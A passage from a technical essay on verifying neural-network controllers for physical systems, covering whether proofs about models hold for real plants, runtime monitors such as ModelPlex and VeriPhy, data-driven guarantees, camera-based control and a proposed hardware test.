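Mitsch's two-step method fits these strengths well. An AI system could prove the control envelope safe, and a VNN-COMP tool could check that the network stays inside it. The second check would have to cover the whole operating domain, which is much harder than checking small changes to one photograph. But it would avoid the repeated growth that kept CORA from verifying the docking spacecraft.

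Better proofs don't fix a weak specification. An AI system could prove the cruise-control requirement instantly, and the proof would still hold for a car that never brakes. Language models can suggest stronger requirements, but people have to decide whether five seconds is long enough and how hard the lead car may brake.

### What would settle it

The sceptics are right so far about the size of the problems that tools have solved, but their stronger claim, that proofs can't scale, has much less support. The two changes that helped most, training on sets and using AI to find proofs, are recent. Researchers are also still looking for better compromises between precision and scale. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for example, computes sets backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the start.

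Certifying a learned controller already in practical use would be one way to refute the sceptics. The tokamak network is a good candidate because it has far more inputs and outputs than any controller in ARCH-COMP. The certificate would have to cover the full operating domain for a whole experiment, including sensor errors and delays, and a small independent program would have to check it.

A single success could still be luck. To measure scaling, the competition needs a series of problems that differ only in size, and Sasaki and colleagues already want larger networks and richer plants. The cruise-control benchmark could grow into a convoy, with three more states for each extra car. It would also need a longer time limit, so that the cars have to brake. Suppose the two-car version still takes CORA about three seconds. A convoy of ten would then take about ten years if each added car multiplied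 the time by ten, but under seven minutes if the time grew as the cube of the number of states.

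## Whether a proof about a model holds for the real plant

If a tool certifies a convoy of ten cars, the certificate covers the equations that describe the cars, and may not hold for real cars with worn tyres on a wet road. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He thinks we can expect, at most, a guarantee about a rough approximation of a system's behaviour over a short time.

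Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool, PropCheck, to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the descent, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. A closed-loop proof about the descent would cover more than PropCheck did, but it would need a model of the parachute and the Martian atmosphere.

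The objection is stronger for learned controllers, because engineers often train a controller when they lack equations good enough to compute one, and a proof needs equations too. There are exceptions. Engineers may know a small drone's equations well and train a network only for speed. But for a robot hand turning a screwdriver, nobody has equations with a trustworthy bound on their error.

Steve Omohundro, who had argued alongside Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has tested models and design rules grounded in it. He added that engineers can design a system to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever they are given. Another commenter answered that the approximations linking physics to engineering differ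 between applications, that many come from experiments, and that engineers "vastly overengineer systems" to suppress effects they can't model.

In control, that answer partly supports Omohundro. An overengineered control loop has margin, and a proof can include that margin as a bound on whatever the model leaves out. Nobody has to derive an actuator's lag from particle physics if experiments show that it never exceeds 0.5 seconds, but the guarantee then depends on those experiments. Omohundro reported a forecast by several experts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, but even a prover that good would have to take the actuator's lag as given.

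Some of Dickson's other arguments are weaker when applied to control loops. He doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since that might mean simulating a whole human body for years. A commenter defending Dalrymple and colleagues objected that the actual proposals were for much narrower checks. Specifications for control loops are usually narrow too. To show that a deviation stays below 0.6, an engineer has to model the plant and its disturbances, but not society.

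### Proving a family and testing for membership

A proof can tolerate a wrong model if it covers a whole family of plants. The Lyapunov proof for the running example, with u = −2x and commands limited to 1, holds for every a up to 1.5 and every disturbance up to 0.1. The real plant doesn't have to match any single equation in that family. At positive deviations it only has to satisfy

dx/dt ≤ 1.5x + u + 0.1

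at every moment, with the mirror image at negative ones. A plant whose a drifts with temperature is therefore covered too, as long as a never exceeds 1.5.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) defines a real system as fitting its model if it reaches only states that the model can reach, even if it doesn't reach all of them. Nobody can prove that a system fits, because nobody has an exact description of the real one, but engineers can test it. In *conformance testing*, they run the plant, record its states and commands, and look for any motion that would be impossible under the model. One such motion refutes the model, and it could still appear after any number of runs without one.

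Tests that keep the plant near its target can miss a large error in the model. Suppose a is really 2 and the air is calm, so that the plant moves at 2x + u. This breaks the inequality only when 0.5x exceeds 0.1, so tests that keep the deviation below 0.2 will not reveal the error. But with a = 2, the controller u = −2x only cancels the plant's own growth, and a steady push of 0.1 would increase the deviation until the actuator could no longer hold it. Conformance tests therefore have to reach the largest deviations that the guarantee covers, which may be dangerous on an aircraft.

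If the tests reveal a larger a, the engineer can widen the family. Allowing a to reach 2 lowers the recoverable deviation from 0.6 to 0.45 and requires a gain above 2. A missing actuator lag is harder to account for. Treating the difference between the commanded and delivered effort as a disturbance doesn't work, because that difference is 2 after a sudden reversal from 1 to −1, and recovery is not guaranteed from any deviation once the disturbance can reach 1. The engineer has to notice the lag and add it to the equations instead.

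*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) studies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. It starts with control envelopes that have been proved safe and refines them into specific controllers, which inherit the proof. The proof doesn't establish that the model describes real driving, so the paper uses a monitor that runs in the car to check that separately.

### Checking the model in operation

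That monitor comes from ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer that in effect continues the conformance test for as long as the plant runs. A theorem prover turns the verified model into a formula about two successive measurements and the command between them. If the formula holds for the measured values, the plant's latest step fits the model, so the safety proof applies to it. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Simplex mainly addresses whether the controller is safe, while ModelPlex also checks the plant against the model and uses monitors proved correct.

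Mitsch and Platzer use a tank that must not overflow to show why watching the safety limit itself, though simpler, doesn't work. Once the water passes the maximum level, it is too late to act. Their monitor instead compares each change in level with the chosen flow. If the flow is f litres per second for t seconds, the tank should gain ft litres, with some slack for effects that the model neglects. A larger gain could mean a stuck valve or a bad sensor, and the monitor can detect it while the tank still has room.

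The same idea gives a monitor for the running example. The computer measures the deviation every 0.1 seconds and holds the command u constant in between. Solving dx/dt = 1.5x + u + 0.1 over that interval gives the largest next deviation, x⁺, that the family allows:

x⁺ ≤ 1.162x + 0.108(u + 0.1)

The monitor here uses the right-hand side to check the model after the actuator has carried out a command, whereas a run-time guard uses it to check the command beforehand.

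Suppose the deviation is 0.4 and the command is −0.8. The next reading should then be at most 0.389. If a is really 2 and the air is calm, the reading stays at 0.400, so the monitor detects the error after one step.

If each sensor reading may be wrong by up to s, the monitor must widen its tolerance by 2.162 × s to avoid false alarms, so it catches this discrepancy in one step only if s is below 0.005. With the sensor error of 0.05 assumed in the earlier guarantee, the step would look normal. Comparing readings taken further apart makes the discrepancy easier to detect but delays the alarm.

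Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) found exact predictions too strict for real sensors, so in *VeriPhy* they check only what the safety proof needs. In their example, the monitor requires that a ground robot would not hit an obstacle if it kept its chosen speed until its next decision. At 0.5 metres per second, with 0.1 seconds left, the robot needs at least 5 centimetres of clearance. A small wheel slip that leaves enough room doesn't trigger an alarm.

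VeriPhy also turns the monitors into machine code, with a machine-checked proof for each stage of the translation. If rounding makes it unclear whether a command is safe, the robot uses its backup. Bohrer and colleagues ran the resulting code on ordinary robot hardware. Their proof still assumes that the sensors report the true state.

### When the model is already wrong

After an alarm, the safety proof no longer applies, and neither does any proof that the backup controller is safe. In the example with a = 2, the backup controller u = −2x fails. Full actuator effort, u = −1, would still bring the plant back from x = 0.4, because 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 − 1 is negative. If a were 3, no command could bring it back from there, even in calm air.

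Bohrer and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee a safe fallback once the physical assumptions fail. When VeriPhy's plant monitor raises an alarm, the program leaves its control loop and runs unproven recovery code. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) offers somewhat more hope for systems that sensors observe only partly, since a fallback that acts at the very start of a violation could still recover the plant in the model.

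Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which rejects a command if the plant could become unsafe before the next check when its behavior differs from the model by up to a stated amount. An engineer who has proved safety for values of a up to 1.5 might set this monitor to allow for values up to 2. At a deviation of 0.4, it would reject any command above about −0.45, because the next deviation could exceed 0.45, the most from which a plant with a = 2 can recover. This requires a backup that still works when a is 2, such as full effort.

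With the prediction monitor, engineers need to assume only that the model's error is bounded, rather than that the model is right. Mitsch and Platzer say that safety guarantees are impossible without such a bound. Even where monitors can't keep the plant safe, frequent alarms show engineers that their model needs revising. A log of alarms from a whole fleet would give aviation the kind of regular check on safety assumptions that Vincent found missing.

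### Identifying the plant from data

When engineers have no reliable equations, they can try to derive the guarantee from measurements. Samari and colleagues call a method *indirect* if it first identifies a model from the data, and *direct* if it derives the guarantee from the data without a model.

The indirect route is easy to follow in the running example. Suppose the engineer knows that dx/dt = ax + u + d and that d is at most 0.1, but doesn't know a. A measurement of the rate at deviation x then confines a to within 0.1/|x| of

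(dx/dt − u)/x

A measurement at 0.5 determines a to within 0.2, and one at 0.05 only to within 2. The true a must lie in every such range, so their overlap narrows as measurements accumulate. The engineer then proves safety for every a in the overlap. If the ranges have no overlap, either the equation or the bound on d is wrong, though an overlap doesn't show that they are right.

Samari and colleagues report that the mismatch between an identified model and the plant remains hard to quantify for more complex plants. This restricts indirect methods mainly to linear plants and particular classes of nonlinear ones.

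Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, work with one of those classes. They assume that

dx/dt = A·Z(x, u)

where the engineer knows the list of functions Z, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or sin x₁, but not the coefficients in A. Their program estimates A from data, trains a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function, and uses the solver dReal to check the Lyapunov conditions. They tried it on three simulated plants:

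| Plant | States | Samples | Error in the measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos | 3 | 300 | None |
| Iron ball held up by a magnet | 3 | 50 | None |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 50 | Up to 0.01 |

The solver accepted all three controllers. For the pendulum, the conditions covered every set of coefficients consistent with the noisy data. The region included every angle and all speeds up to 2 radians per second.

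The small samples are less impressive than they look because the list of functions already contains most of the knowledge about the plant. The list for the Lorenz system has six entries, so six well-chosen samples without noise would determine the coefficients exactly. Someone who knows to include sin x₁ for a pendulum already knows most of its physics. If the list omits a term, or if the plant has an actuator lag that nobody measures, more data won't make the guarantee hold for the plant. The pendulum result allows for errors in the data used for identification, but not for gusts while the controller is running.

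The certificates also have a gap near the target, where the solver can't confirm the conditions. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target and analyse it separately. That analysis needs an upper bound on how sharply the equations curve, and they use the largest value found at densely sampled points. The true maximum could be higher, so the stability claim near the target rests partly on sampling. Interval arithmetic could probably close this gap.

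### Guarantees straight from samples

Direct methods need a way to reason about the states between samples. Samari and colleagues sort the resulting guarantees into three kinds. Some are statistical and bound the chance of a violation, some rely on the structure of the plant, and some use *Lipschitz continuity*. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between those states.

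Suppose safety requires some quantity, such as the rate of change of a barrier certificate, to be negative at every state in a region. The engineer measures it at many states and finds it is always −0.1 or lower. If the quantity's Lipschitz constant L is 10, it stays negative at every state less than 0.1/10 = 0.01 from a measured one. The measurements prove the condition for the whole region if every state in it is that close to a measured state.

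If each state variable ranges over one unit, and distance means the largest difference in any one variable, points spaced 0.02 apart are close enough. That takes 50 points per variable:

| State variables | Samples needed | Time at ten samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | About a week |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | About 770 billion years |

Measuring distance in a straight line raises the number of samples for four variables to 100 million. The engineer can use fewer samples wherever the measured margin is larger, but doubling the margin everywhere would still require about 6 × 10¹⁶ samples for twelve variables. The curse of dimensionality therefore limits direct proofs as well as computed ones, and each sample in a direct proof may be an experiment on a real machine.

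The proof also requires a bound on L, which depends on the unknown plant. L must be at least as large as the steepest change in the data, but the quantity could change more steeply between samples. If L were 50, the quantity could climb from −0.1 to 0.4 and fall back between points 0.02 apart. An upper bound on L therefore has to come from physics, such as the maximum stiffness of a spring. When a robot's finger touches a hard surface, the force changes so abruptly that L may be enormous, and a model with instantaneous contact has no finite L.

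Knowing the plant's structure can save far more samples. In the running example, two runs with the same disturbance can't cross, so the one that starts further out stays further out. A single run from 0.4 under the strongest outward push therefore gives an upper limit for every run that starts between 0 and 0.4. But the engineer must know that the plant preserves this order, and larger plants often don't.

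All these guarantees also assume that the plant still behaves as it did when the data were collected. A new payload or a worn bearing can invalidate an identified model or a Lipschitz constant even if the controller stays the same.

### Cameras

A camera is the hardest part of the loop to model. Engineers can write approximate equations for how a car moves, but no equation gives the image its camera will record, because it depends on shadows, rain, dirt and everything else in view.

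Lin and colleagues replace the camera and the network that interprets its images with the true state plus an error, x + e, so they don't have to model the images. They let e take the worst value within a bound at every moment. Any camera fits this description if the bound is large enough, but a large bound may make the proof fail, as it did for the taxiing aircraft once the bound covered 99.7% of the measured errors.

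The engineer can then change the controller instead of the camera. Lin and colleagues recomputed the safe region at 99.7% for different settings of the two gains that steer the aircraft, and found some that kept it on the runway. They also found that a controller that reacts too strongly to sideways position overcorrects after a false reading and steers the aircraft off the runway. Reacting too strongly to heading can let the aircraft drift off course while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

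The running example involves a similar choice. With a = 1.5, a disturbance of 0.1 and a constant sensor error of 0.05, a gain of 2 can leave the plant 0.4 from its target. A gain of 3 reduces this to 0.17.

Some proofs fail because of limitations in the verification tool. In a simpler test with a rover, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets of states. The region that NNV could not certify as safe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one their method could not certify, and the ratio grew as the analysis covered a longer period. A better calculation can therefore extend a guarantee to larger camera errors, but it can't show that the error bound will hold on a real runway.

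Ma and colleagues instead train a network to imitate the camera. This generator takes the vehicle's state and ten random numbers, which stand for things like lighting and road texture, and produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. Connecting the generator to the controller forms a single network from state to command, and the verifier α,β-CROWN can bound that network's output for all values of the random numbers. They trained generators on 20,000 images for each of two simulators, then adapted one generator to a real one-tenth-scale car with 400 hand-labelled images.

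Their guarantee assumes that every image the real camera can record lies within ε of some image the generator can produce. In practice, they say, this depends on having enough training data and an expressive enough generator. Neither gives a value for ε. If ε limits the change in each pixel, a bright reflection on a dark road that the generator never learned to produce would require an ε covering most of the range from black to white. The verifier could then prove almost nothing about the controller's command. A proof built on a generator is therefore much better evidence about scenes like those in the training data than about unusual ones.

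Ma and colleagues scored the small car on how close it stayed to the centre of its lane, added up over each run. By that measure, making the controller verifiable did little harm to its ordinary driving. Dickson's objection, however, concerns how often the car left its lane after a start that the verifier had certified as safe, which the score can't show.

### An experiment on real hardware

To measure that figure, a team could certify a controller for a drone or small car and publish the full guarantee before the first run, including every item on the earlier checklist. A second team would then choose payloads, battery levels and wind within the published bounds. Motion-capture cameras outside the control loop would record the true state, so that a bad onboard sensor couldn't hide a failure. Each run would have one of four results:

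| | Guarantee kept | Guarantee broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed assumptions held** | The expected result | An error in the proof or code, or an assumption that nobody listed |
| **A listed assumption failed** | The margin absorbed the error | The model was wrong enough to matter |

If 3,000 one-minute runs passed without a broken guarantee, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that a guarantee is broken in at most one run in 1,000. The runs would take 50 hours of flying or driving. The second team should also search for the worst conditions within the bounds, but count those runs separately because they don't represent ordinary use.

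The experiment needs to compare the proved controllers with unproved ones that perform equally well on average. If the unproved controllers broke the same limits in 2% of runs and the proved ones in 0.5%, about 1,150 runs of each would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller difference would take more runs to detect.

Several teams would each need to test their own plant, because the result depends heavily on how well the engineers chose their bounds. At least one plant should involve contact and one should steer by camera, since Dickson's objection is strongest in those cases and tests using only drones and motion capture would miss them. If most guarantees broke after a listed assumption failed, engineers would next need better measurements and monitors, but if most broke while every listed assumption held, they would first have to find the missing assumptions.
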